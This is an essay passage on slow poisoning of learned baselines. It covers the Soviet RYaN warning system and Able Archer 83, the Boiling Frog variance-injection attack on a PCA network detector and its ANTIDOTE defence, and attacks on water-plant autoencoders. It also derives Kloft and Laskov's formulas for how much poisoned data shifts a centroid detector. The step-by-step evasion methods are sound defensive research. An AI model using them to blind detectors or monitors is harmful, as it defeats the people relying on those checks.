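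Anything that made the United States look stronger also lowered the Soviet score. For example, a score of 60 would fall to 45 if analysts raised their estimate of American power by a third and left the Soviet estimate unchanged. Some Soviet estimates of American weapons were too high. Warsaw Pact sources put the range of the Pershing II, a missile that arrived in West Germany in late 1983, at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach the Moscow area. Its real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to do so. It is unclear whether the wrong figure went into the model.

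The board thought even accurate data would have produced alarming results. Using American simulations that approximated the model, it estimated that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. It also suspected that a numerical score appealed to the Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

### Reports that Moscow had asked for

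In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made it the KGB's top priority to warn of an attack. In February 1983, three months after he became Soviet leader, KGB headquarters ordered its stations in NATO countries to report on the subject every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

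Regular reports of finding nothing can help analysts establish a baseline, but the KGB's London station sent Moscow whatever it could find. In March 1984 its chief had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The story came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The station sent another urgent message after a junior officer heard a BBC report about cruise missiles. KGB reports did not usually name their sources, so headquarters could easily have mistaken press stories for secret intelligence.

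Moscow had also asked for evidence of blood drives, so the London station reported a local campaign for blood donors. Headquarters praised the report as especially interesting, which encouraged the station to send more like it. Yet none of the London officers working on RYaN believed an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

Much of this account depends on Oleg Gordievsky, who was second in command of the London station and secretly worked for Britain. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer of files from the Stasi, East Germany's security service, quotes him calling the process "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Gordievsky also described a large computer model that compared the two sides' strength, but he placed it in the Soviet defence ministry, not the KGB.

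East German records support part of his story. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984), Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, recorded talks with a KGB delegation that August. He wrote that the KGB did not give its field officers the full list of indicators, partly to avoid "boilerplate language" in their reports. The KGB evidently knew that officers with a checklist might repeat it back.

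The KGB's full catalogue contained 292 indicators, and its length was itself a problem. If each indicator appeared for innocent reasons in one week out of fifty, independently of the others, observers would see about six in an average week and would have a week with none only about once every seven years. The delegation's leader, Lev Shapkin, warned Wolf about being deceived by a large number of signs and wanted to list only those that an attack would require. He added that about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack might produce few of the signs on the list.

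Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who commented on the Stasi files, found that the catalogue had no numerical weights and no set number of indicators that would trigger a warning, which is another reason to distinguish it from the computer model. The board believed that trivial reports entered the RYaN database, but there is no evidence that a story about blood donors ever changed the score.

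### American pressure

The United States also influenced what Soviet observers saw. Former American officials have described flights in which bombers approached Soviet airspace and turned back, as well as naval exercises close to Soviet territory. These operations were meant to unsettle Soviet defences. An observer looking for preparations for an attack would have seen real aircraft and ships behaving in threatening ways.

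The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board heard that American commanders had wide freedom in how they exercised their forces, and that some ran more aggressive exercises than others. The FBI told the board that American agencies had sometimes used double agents to pass the Soviets material that could suggest the United States was able and willing to strike first. The board did not compare particular American operations with Soviet reactions or investigate the American deception programmes of the time, so it is impossible to say how much these activities added to Soviet fears.

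These activities were probably not data poisoning, because American intelligence got detailed information about the model only in 1987. The United States also had nothing to gain from convincing Soviet leaders that it was about to launch a nuclear attack.

### Able Archer 83

Every year, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a headquarters exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of a larger series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. Among several changes from previous exercises, it simulated moving NATO forces from normal readiness through several stages of alert, rather than having them on general alert throughout.

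The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) shows how such an exercise might have looked to a Soviet observer. It dates from the year after the exercise, so it is only a rough guide to what the KGB was looking for in November 1983. The table compares some of its indicators with details of the 1983 manoeuvres from the National Security Archive (2013), Schaefer and colleagues, and the advisory board.

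| Indicator in the catalogue | What happened in autumn 1983 |
|---|---|
| Mass flights of troops from the United States to Europe | 170 flights carried 19,000 soldiers under radio silence |
| Staffs move to reserve command centres | Commands moved to alternate war headquarters |
| Significant changes in military communications | NATO used a new message format for releasing nuclear weapons |
| Troops receive protective gear | Participants put on gear in response to simulated chemical attacks |
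| Nuclear weapons leave storage and go to units | Some American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads |

NATO's nuclear consultations were another indicator. In its instructions of February 1983, the KGB described them as probably one of the stages of immediate preparation for an attack, and estimated that a strike would come within seven to ten days of NATO's preliminary decision. An exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons would therefore have resembled the last stage before an attack.

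The catalogue gave conflicting guidance about exercises. Under one entry, observers were to look for unusual activity at NATO headquarters only when no large command exercise was taking place. Under another, they were to look for troops held at high readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises". An officer who followed the first entry would have discounted much of Able Archer, while one who followed the second would have found it more suspicious.

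A real attack should also have produced signs that an exercise did not require. The catalogue included the evacuation of officials' families, the closure of major museums, the mass slaughter of livestock and the transfer of bank assets to Switzerland. Comparing the missing signs with those present would have given observers good reason to doubt that war was coming. But officers looking for alarming news were more likely to report a troop flight than a museum that was still open.

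### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

Parts of the Soviet military reacted strongly to Able Archer. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Some forces moved nuclear weapons from storage to their units by helicopter, and some stayed at 30-minute readiness around the clock. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. According to Gordievsky, Moscow also sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases.

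The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of their concern hard to judge. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support the view that some senior figures feared a Western first strike under cover of the autumn exercises. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, argued that Soviet preparations for war were more than propaganda because they had been expensive and unpopular at home.

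American intelligence agencies had officially concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The agencies thought frightened leaders would have put their forces on alert much more widely. The board thought this conclusion was too confident, because the agencies knew little about how Soviet leaders made decisions and might have missed a cautious, partly hidden alert. The suspension of flights was also ambiguous, because it coincided with the holiday marking the Bolshevik Revolution.

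In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) uses Eastern bloc archives to argue that Able Archer did not nearly cause a war. He writes that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly and that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. Wolf's note supports the second point, since the KGB did not create the division that was to run RYaN until July 1984. East Germany did not begin systematic collection until 1985. However, London was already sending reports in 1983, and the board dated the computer model to 1979. Miles is probably right that no complete warning system existed that November, but Soviet leaders could have feared an attack without one.

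The leaders' private remarks are better evidence of their views, and they suggest worry rather than panic. In 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Fischer concludes that Soviet leaders were nervous but not terrified. But neither remark dates from November, and Andropov's public warnings were much darker.

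There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders worried about a first strike in the early 1980s, and fairly good evidence that some commanders took precautions against one during Able Archer. The evidence that the leaders expected an attack that week is weak. The text of the November telegram has never been published, and historians have not found the RYaN reports for that month. Those documents and a record of what Andropov and his defence minister heard about the exercise could settle much of the dispute.

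### False alarms instead of silence

RYaN encouraged Soviet officers to see ordinary activity as preparation for an attack. This made a false alarm more likely, whereas conditioning makes a missed attack more likely.

NATO's annual exercises could have reassured Soviet observers, as Egypt's had reassured Israel. A model trained on earlier Able Archer exercises would have learned that most of the signs were harmless, although it might still have reacted to the changes in 1983. RYaN's experts instead worked from a theory of how war would begin, and in Warsaw Pact exercises NATO's surprise attack always started from a large training manoeuvre. An indicator remained as important after another harmless year unless someone revised the list. It was therefore hard to condition RYaN to ignore warning signs, but the system was prone to repeating the same false alarm.

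A false alarm could have been at least as dangerous as a missed attack. Soviet doctrine favoured striking first if a large NATO nuclear attack appeared imminent, so a mistaken warning from RYaN might have started a nuclear war. An American response to the Soviet alert could have made such a warning more convincing. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness, and the board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

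Even KGB officers eventually grew tired of RYaN. When the acting head of the London station raised it with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, the colleague reportedly replied with "a strong Russian expletive". By then, according to the board, the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. But the programme kept growing for a time, and in April 1989 the KGB was still producing monthly reports on signs of a nuclear attack.

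## An experiment in poisoning a network detector slowly

Unlike RYaN's list of indicators, a model that learns from recent data changes without anyone deciding to revise it. In 2008 a group from the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel showed how an attacker could make such a model overlook an attack by altering its training data a little more each week.

The detector monitored a computer network rather than a border, but it used a rolling baseline. The researchers could measure how often it missed an attack before and after the poisoning, which historians of 1973 cannot do.

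### How the detector learned what was normal

The data came from Abilene, the backbone of the American research network Internet2. Abilene had 12 main nodes, and its operators could easily measure the total traffic on each link but not the separate flows between pairs of nodes. The data covered 54 links, counting each direction separately, and each link was measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

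The detector looked for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that it can't serve its users. On a busy link, a flood can be hard to tell from an ordinary peak, so the detector examined all the links together using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in data with many variables.

Suppose two links carry much of the same traffic. Their volumes rise and fall together, so a graph of one against the other shows a long, narrow cloud of points. PCA first finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, the direction in which the data vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining variation at right angles to all those before it. Abilene's 54 links give 54 such directions, but the first four accounted for most of the variation.

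The detector treated movement along those four directions as normal. It split each new measurement into the part those directions explained and a remainder, called the residual, and raised an alert if the residual was too large. A flood between two cities would usually leave a large residual, because traffic would rise along one route without the usual changes elsewhere.

PCA chooses its directions by variance, a measure of how widely data spread around their average, and an attacker can increase variance. Before flooding a route, the attacker sends useless traffic, known as chaff, along it in irregular amounts. This makes traffic on the route vary more, so the normal directions tilt towards that route. When the flood comes, those directions account for more of it, leaving a smaller residual. If the same flood leaves half the residual it would have left before, the attacker can send roughly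 twice as much without setting off an alert.

Chaff has the most effect when it is added at the busiest moments. Suppose the traffic on a link alternates between 90 and 110 units. Adding 10 units all the time raises the average from 100 to 110 but leaves the spread unchanged. Adding 20 units only at the peaks raises the average by the same amount, but the traffic now alternates between 90 and 130, which doubles the spread and quadruples the variance.

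### One week of extra traffic

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) compared two ways of adding chaff, or junk traffic. One added a fixed amount at random moments. The other added more chaff the further traffic rose above its average, and it worked better. To use this second method, the attacker had to control a single node and know the traffic entering there. The attacker could add traffic but could not remove any or falsify the network's measurements.

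*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the fullest account of the tests. The group trained the detector on one week of August 2004 and tested it on the next, choosing the two weeks on which it missed the fewest attacks. They simulated a flood on each of 144 flows in each of the 2,016 intervals, or 290,304 attacks in all. In the table, the figure for the 18% increase comes from Nelson, and the rest come from the 2008 results.

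| Extra traffic on the affected links | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% for one week | About 8% |
| 10% for one week | 24% |
| About 18% for one week | 50% |
| 5% more each week for three weeks | 50% |

In Nelson's later analysis, the detector missed 28% of floods with 10% more traffic, slightly above the original figure. A hypothetical attacker who knew the current and future traffic on every link would have raised that share to 38%. With 20% more traffic, the detector was little better than chance at telling floods from normal traffic, whatever threshold its operators set.

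The detector protected a few routes poorly even when it had learned from clean data. On the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, a flood left only a small residual. Without chaff, an attacker could exploit this weakness only if the intended target happened to be one of those routes, but chaff let the attacker choose a target first and then weaken the detector there.

### Three weeks of slow growth

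The gradual attack exploited the weekly retraining. Each week the detector retrained on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any measurements it had flagged as abnormal. This precaution removed much of a large dose of chaff but let most of a small dose through. The next model then treated that dose as normal, which allowed a slightly larger one to pass the following week. The group called the method Boiling Frog, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly enough.

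When traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff. Growth of 15% a week was more conspicuous, and the detector at first rejected much more of the chaff. After about a month, the rejection rate fell to the same level because the chaff that got through had distorted the model. This faster schedule raised the miss rate above 70% within three weeks. An attacker who added 2% a week could still raise it above 50% by the tenth week.

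Three successive weekly increases of 5% leave traffic about 16% above its starting level, close to the 18% increase that had the same effect in a single week. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes the benefit of the gradual attack as much less chaff in return for a moderately longer campaign, but the attack is harder to notice mainly because each step is small. An operator who compares each week with the one before sees growth of 5%, which could easily be innocent, but would see most of the change by comparing the last week with the first.

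The 50% figure for gradual poisoning comes from simulated traffic. On the real six-month record, the detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without poisoning. The group therefore generated artificial traffic with the daily and weekly cycles of the real flows but no long-term drift. Nelson argued that PCA works best on steady traffic, so an attack that succeeds there could probably succeed in more realistic conditions. This is plausible, but irregular traffic would also make it harder for the attacker to predict the effect of a given amount of chaff.

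### ANTIDOTE

PCA is easy to poison because a few extreme values can have a large effect on variance. The numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have an average of 12 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.6. If the last number changes to 100, the average rises to about 29 and the standard deviation to about 40.

The median, or middle value, is 12 both before and after the change. The median absolute deviation is a measure of spread from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with such problems. It is the median distance of the numbers from their median, and here it is 1 in both cases. An attacker would have to control about half the data to move it as far as they liked.

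Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) used this idea in *Antidote* to build a more resistant detector. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which the median absolute deviation, not the variance, is largest. No simple formula gives the exact answer, so it tries many angles and refines the best one. The original detector's alert threshold was based on a bell curve, but real residuals included more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so ANTIDOTE uses a distribution that allows for them and fits it with medians.

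On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original. When the attacker added more chaff at busy moments, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA at every level of chaff. It was also much harder to poison slowly. After ten weeks in which the chaff grew by 2% a week, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% of attacks, while PCA missed more than half. With growth of 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE's misses rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the chaff became large enough for the detector to recognise and discard.

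ANTIDOTE was least effective against the crudest attack, which added a constant amount of chaff at random moments. This shifted roughly half the data by the same amount, and no method of this type can easily identify the normal half. Even so, the attack did little damage compared with what the better attacks did to PCA.

Nelson did not establish how ANTIDOTE would perform against the worst possible attack. The most sophisticated attack in the tests was designed to defeat a different detector, PCA, so its failure against ANTIDOTE is only limited evidence that ANTIDOTE is safe.

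### Detectors in water plants

Researchers studying industrial plants at first reached a more reassuring conclusion. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai tried to poison an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal readings reconstructs similar readings accurately, so a large error suggests something is wrong. The data came from a small water-treatment plant built for security research in Singapore.

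The attacker in this study controls a sensor and sends false readings to both the plant's controller and the detector. For example, reporting a low water level in a full tank makes the controller keep filling it until it overflows. The attacker knows everything about the detector and can shift the readings towards the planned attack in steps, and the plant retrains the detector after each step. The plant does not retrain on data that the detector has flagged, so each step must be small enough to avoid raising an alert.

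None of the ten relevant attacks in the plant's records could be hidden at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the attacks down, four went undetected. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and a stricter threshold stopped the fourth.

Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that physics protected the detector. The water level in a tank depends on the flow in and out, so a false level conflicts with the other readings. They also thought the network's small size helped, because the network had too few adjustable parameters to learn the attack without making errors on normal data.

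Two years later, an extended study largely reversed the result. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) retested seven of the ten attacks, all involving false water levels. The simpler of their two poisoning methods hid all seven from a detector that examined very short stretches of data, and six from detectors that examined longer ones. These detectors used three or four related signals, so extra sensors were less reliable protection than they had seemed.

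The later study used a modified detector and recreated the attacks by altering normal readings, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. The first study had used the recorded attacks, some of which went far outside the range seen in training. The 2022 result matters more to a defender because one successful method is enough to show that a detector is vulnerable, while a failed attempt may only mean that the attacker has not yet found the right method.

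Kravchik and colleagues found practical limits to their methods. Given unlimited time, they could make the detector accept almost any attack on artificial signals, but larger attacks often needed several times more poisoned data than the original training data. Over such a long campaign, ordinary changes in a working plant would weaken the poison, and a human operator would be more likely to notice the poisoning.

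The network traffic in these experiments dates from 2004, and one of the 2022 autoencoders had only about 68,000 parameters, so we cannot use any of the percentages to estimate how often a current detector would fail. Gradual drift is still a concern for newer designs. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* discusses how detectors based on world models, which learn to predict how a system will behave, can fail to notice it.

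### From network traffic to armies

The poisoning method is relevant to military warning, though the percentages are not. Records of chaff traffic, like those of an army's exercises, are accurate, so a check for forgeries would have found nothing wrong. In both cases, when a model retrains on recent data, activity it did not flag last time can become part of what it treats as normal.

Irregular activity can also be more useful to an attacker than a steady increase. Irregular chaff widened the range of traffic that PCA accepted as normal. Egypt's varied call-ups may similarly have widened the range of activity that Israeli observers accepted as normal in 1973.

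The water-plant studies are closer to fakery, because the attacker sends false readings. A false water level has to agree with the measured flow, just as a column of decoy tanks has to agree with evidence about fuel deliveries and radio traffic. A real exercise passes these checks easily because its tanks, fuel deliveries and radio traffic are consistent with each other. Extra sensors therefore help mainly by covering preparations that the exercises leave out.

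The largest difference is the amount of data. The network detector received 6,048 measurements of each link in three weeks. An army that held four large exercises a year would take more than 1,500 years to hold that many. Satellites might photograph a single exercise hundreds of times, but those images would provide only one data point about the usual size of an exercise.

This scarcity both helps and hinders an attacker. One unusual exercise out of four changes a yearly average far more than one unusual five-minute interval out of 2,016 changes a weekly average, so a state might need only a few repetitions. But analysts can study each large exercise in detail, which nobody does for every interval of network traffic. The campaign would also take years, and by the end the defender might have replaced the model or the attacker might have a new government.

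Robust statistics offer less protection when there are so few events. If a model uses the median size of the last five annual exercises, three large ones are enough to raise the median to the new level. If build-ups occur in half of all ordinary weeks, as in the earlier likelihood-ratio example, the attacker has already done enough to make the median absolute deviation unreliable.

A foreign army would usually know less about the detector than did the attackers in the water-plant studies, who could test each step on a copy of it. It can't see another state's alerts, though it can watch for responses such as Israel's partial mobilisation in the spring of 1973.

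Measuring the damage would be harder for a military staff than it was for Rubinstein's group, which could simulate hundreds of thousands of floods and count how many the detector missed. The staff has very few real invasions to test a model on, and simulated ones would reflect the staff's own assumptions about how an attack would begin. The model's miss rate could rise from 4% to 50% without anyone being able to measure the change.

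A defender could instead estimate how much poisoning the model can withstand. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, does this for three common types of detector by estimating the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker would need to make each one classify an attack as normal. It checks the estimates on standard test data. For a military model, the equivalent would be the number of exercises the other state would need to hold, which analysts could compare with the number it has already held.

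## How far an attacker can shift a learned baseline

The network experiments measured how much one kind of traffic could distort one detector. For a simpler detector, a short calculation gives the number of observations an attacker needs to shift the baseline by a given distance, and shows when no number would be enough. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) gives the fullest version of this calculation. The result depends mostly on whether the detector discards old data and how much of the new data the attacker supplies.

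### A centre and a radius

The detector uses the average of past observations as the centre of what it treats as normal. It raises an alert when a new observation lies further from the centre than a fixed radius. It adds observations inside the radius to the average but, as in the network experiments, leaves out flagged ones, so an attacker can move the centre only with observations that look normal at the time.

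Suppose the detector tracks only the size of a neighbouring army's exercises. The average is 20,000 troops and the radius is 10,000, so an exercise of up to 30,000 troops passes without an alert. An invasion force of 60,000 would trigger one unless the neighbour first raised the average to 50,000, a shift of three radii. Kloft and Laskov measure every shift in radii and denote it *D*.

Most real detectors compare many features at once, so the average is a point in a space with many dimensions. This changes little, because the attacker only has to move the average along a straight line toward the intended attack.

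The attacker's best choice is always an observation on that line, exactly one radius from the centre, because a closer one would move the average less and the detector would discard one further away. In the example, the first exercise would have 30,000 troops. That raises the average slightly, so the next exercise can be slightly larger.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows how the detector works and where its centre is. This assumption is standard in computer security, where a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also assume at first that the attacker supplies every new observation.

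### Keeping every observation

Suppose the detector starts with *n* observations and never discards any. The first attack observation is one of *n* + 1 in the new average, so it moves the centre by 1/(*n* + 1) of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack observations, the total shift is

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*).

The steps keep shrinking because each new observation competes with a larger stock of old ones. This sum is never more than the natural logarithm of 1 + *i*/*n*. Rearranging that gives the smallest number of observations that could produce a shift of *D*:

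*i* ≥ *n*(*e*ᴰ − 1), where *e* is about 2.718.

With 100 starting observations and a target shift of three radii, the attacker must add at least 100 × (20.09 − 1), or about 1,909, observations. Adding up the fractions one by one gives 1,919. Each further radius multiplies the total amount of data by about 2.7, which soon makes a large shift impractical.

This result is older than Kloft and Laskov's paper. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis of the detector to Blaine Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Anthony Joseph in 2006. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the same formula and also covers a detector that retrains in rounds instead of after every observation. One round can move the centre by at most one radius, however much data the attacker sends, because every accepted observation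 lies within a radius of the old centre. A shift of three radii therefore takes at least three rounds, which could mean three days if the model retrains nightly or three years if it retrains annually.

### Discarding old observations

A detector that keeps every past observation adapts very slowly, so designers usually limit its memory. In the simplest version that Kloft and Laskov analyse, each new observation receives a weight of 1/*n* and the old average receives the rest. Each attack observation moves the centre by 1/*n* of a radius. The steps no longer shrink, so a shift of *D* radii takes *nD* attack observations, or 300 when *n* = 100 and *D* = 3.

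| Shift in radii | Observations needed if the detector keeps everything | Observations needed with a memory of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 | 14,741 | 500 |

Keeping a long history of data offers hardly any protection when the attack lies close to the edge of normal. It helps only when the attacker has to move the baseline's centre a long way.

A true rolling baseline is even easier to move because it drops its oldest observations. Once the attack is under way, these lie well behind the average, so dropping them also pushes the average forward. If the original 100 observations all sat at the starting average, shifting the baseline by three radii would take about 169 attack observations instead of 300.

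Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks on a detector that dropped the old observation most similar to each new one, a rule that might seem safer because it would keep the remaining data varied. The detector started with 100 random observations, and its centre still moved at a steady rate. When the data had many features, the centre moved faster than under the simplest rule.

### When other data pull the average back

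An attacker rarely supplies all the data. Suppose each new observation comes from the attacker with probability *v* and is otherwise honest, and that honest observations average out at the original centre. When the centre has moved by *D* radii, an attack observation still pulls it forward by 1/*n* of a radius. An honest observation pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two forces balance when

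*v* = (1 − *v*)*D*, or *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*).

The expected shift can approach this limit but never exceed it.

| Attacker's share of the data | Largest expected shift in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 15% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 100% | No limit |

This is much better protection than a long memory. An attacker who supplies half the data and needs to shift the centre by three radii will almost certainly fail, even with unlimited time. Random variation can move the centre somewhat past its expected position, but this variation becomes small when *n* is large.

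The protection weakens quickly as the attacker's share of the data rises. If the attacker supplies 90% of the data and the memory is 100, the limit is nine radii, and the expected shift reaches three radii after about 405 observations. An attacker who supplied all the data would need 300, so the 10% that is honest makes the shift take about a third longer.

The limit depends on four assumptions: the detector starts from clean data, its radius stays fixed, honest data keeps the same average, and the detector accepts every honest observation. In practice, once the centre has moved, some honest observations on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises.

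A more general result suggests that the attacker's share of the training data matters for other kinds of learning too. Barreno and colleagues cite a proof by Kearns and Li that a system learning to classify examples can generally keep its error rate below *ε* only if the attacker controls less than *ε*/(1 + *ε*) of the training data. For an error rate of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the data.

### The test on web requests

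Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on ten days of web traffic recorded at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They drew a random sample of 2,950 requests from the 145,069 sent to a web server. They took 20 types of attack, each exploiting a flaw in web software, from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems with permission.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all new data. The detector had learned from 250 normal requests, and its radius was wide enough that only 0.1% of them would have set off an alert. Whenever it accepted a new request, it dropped the most similar old one. All 20 attacks eventually passed as normal, using roughly 5 to 88 poisoned requests each, or 2% to 35% of the original data. The centre moved about half as fast as the simplest theory predicts, partly because the attacker had to send valid web requests and could not always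 construct the ideal one.

Kloft and Laskov then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. They measured how far outside the radius each type of attack lay and put that distance into the formula. Five types needed between 5.5% and 10% of the traffic, and the other fifteen needed between 13% and 15.2%.

These 20 figures are calculated from measured distances. Kloft and Laskov simulated only the two extreme cases, and the formula predicted both well. The attack furthest from normal was predicted to need 15.2% of the traffic, and it succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. The closest was predicted to need 5.5%, and it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

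The attacker needed to control only 5% to 15% of the traffic because every attack lay less than a fifth of a radius outside normal. For an attack three radii outside, the attacker would need to control 75%. The web results support the formula, but the 5% to 15% range applies only to these attacks and this way of describing requests.

### Halting updates when false alarms rise

Generating even 15% of a busy website's traffic would be expensive, but Kloft and Laskov proposed a further safeguard, which uses false alarms to measure the attack's progress. As the centre moves towards the attack, it moves away from some legitimate requests, which start to set off alerts. If too many do, the system stops updating or returns to an earlier, safe version.

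This defence also limits how much honest data the detector discards, because updates stop once the false alarm rate reaches a low ceiling. If the attacker supplies 5% of the data and the ceiling is 0.5%, the largest expected shift rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

The ceiling is hard to choose. If it is too low, ordinary variation keeps updates switched off almost permanently, and if it is too high, the attack can finish before anyone reacts. Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% reasonable for their traffic. They suggested holding back new data for a period such as 24 hours, estimating the false alarm rate, and only then letting the detector learn from it. A busy web server receives enough requests in a day for this estimate.

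### What a state controls

Kloft and Laskov did not study armies, so everything in this part is inference from their formulas. The most obvious difference is that web traffic includes data from many honest users, while a state produces nearly all the observations of its own forces. If the state is willing to shape everything its army does, *v* is close to 1 and the limit of *v*/(1 − *v*) gives little protection.

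The protection depends on what the detector averages. Suppose it averages weekly activity levels, and the army holds four week-long exercises a year. If the other 48 weeks are ordinary, the attacker controls 4 of the 52 data points, or about 8%, and could shift the average by less than a tenth of a radius. Exercising in half of all weeks could shift it by one radius. A shift of three radii would require exercises in at least 39 weeks, which few armies could sustain.

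If the detector instead averages the sizes of the exercises, quiet weeks do not count, so the army supplies every observation and *v* is 1. The army is then limited only by how many exercises it can hold. The table uses the earlier example of the neighbour that wants to raise the average from 20,000 troops to 50,000, and assumes that the detector has learned from ten past exercises.

| What the detector keeps | Exercises needed | Time at four a year |
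|---|---|---|
| Every exercise | At least 191 | 48 years |
| A running average with a memory of ten | 30 | 7.5 years |
| The last ten exercises | 18 | 4.5 years |
| The last ten, including any it has flagged | 8 | 2 years |

The first three rows follow Kloft and Laskov in discarding flagged data. A military model might keep it. If analysts label every exercise that ends peacefully as a week without an attack, that week's data is used for training even if the exercise caused an alarm. The neighbour could then hold eight exercises of 60,000 troops, and all eight would set off alerts, but a ninth force of the same size, which could be the invasion, would not.

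Keeping flagged exercises out of the data increases the time the neighbour needs from two years to four and a half, and forces it to enlarge its exercises gradually. In each of the first three cases, however, the last exercise before the invasion would have at least 58,000 troops, so the neighbour would have to assemble nearly the whole invasion force in view of the defender's satellites and then send it home. Such exercises can't make a force look normal if it is far larger than anything seen before. Egypt's final deployment in October 1973 was still unprecedented, despite its earlier exercises.

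A foreign army also doesn't know the radius. An exercise that is too large causes an alert and may gain nothing, so the army might play safe and go only half a radius beyond the average each time. Against the running average, this doubles the campaign to 15 years. Against a detector that keeps everything, it raises the minimum from 48 years to about 1,000, because the exponent in the formula doubles. Keeping the alert threshold secret therefore slows an attacker much more when the model learns from a longer history.

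Halting updates would work less well than it did for web traffic, because the defence relies on honest observations to show that the centre has moved. The nearest military equivalent of an honest observation would be an exercise of the old, ordinary size. With the average at 50,000 troops, a detector that flags differences in both directions would flag an exercise of 20,000 as unusually small. But most warning systems flag only unusually high activity, and the neighbour could stop holding small exercises. Four observations a year would also be too few to estimate a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

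### Adapting and being led

A defender could avoid most of these problems by never discarding old data, but the baseline would then adjust slowly when an army changes for innocent reasons. Suppose the neighbour reorganises and its exercises permanently grow from 20,000 troops to 29,000. A baseline that uses the last ten exercises would fully adjust after ten more, which takes 2.5 years. A baseline that keeps everything would close only nine-tenths of the gap after 90 exercises, or 22.5 years. If the new size were 35,000, a detector that discards flagged data would never adjust to it and would raise an alert at every exercise.

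Any rule that lets a baseline follow innocent change also lets an adversary move it just as fast. Barreno and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a system that relies more on prior knowledge is less flexible, but one that learns more from the data "becomes more vulnerable to attack".

Normal drift in the data can also hide an attack. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes this risk in automated greenhouses, where a detector has to keep retraining because plants grow and heating changes with the seasons. An attacker could add small abnormal readings to that drift until the detector accepted dangerous conditions. The paper presents a threat model rather than an experiment, but Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) had already shown in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control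 Systems* that retraining exposes neural networks to such poisoning. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that poisoning has received much less direct study than evasion.

A statistical alarm for drift doesn't solve the problem, because it detects that the data have changed but not why. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared such alarms with the times when an attacker had altered the training data of a detector for connected devices. None of the alarms coincided with an altered sample when the attacker changed the labels, and few did when the attacker added noise (in one case, one of 24).

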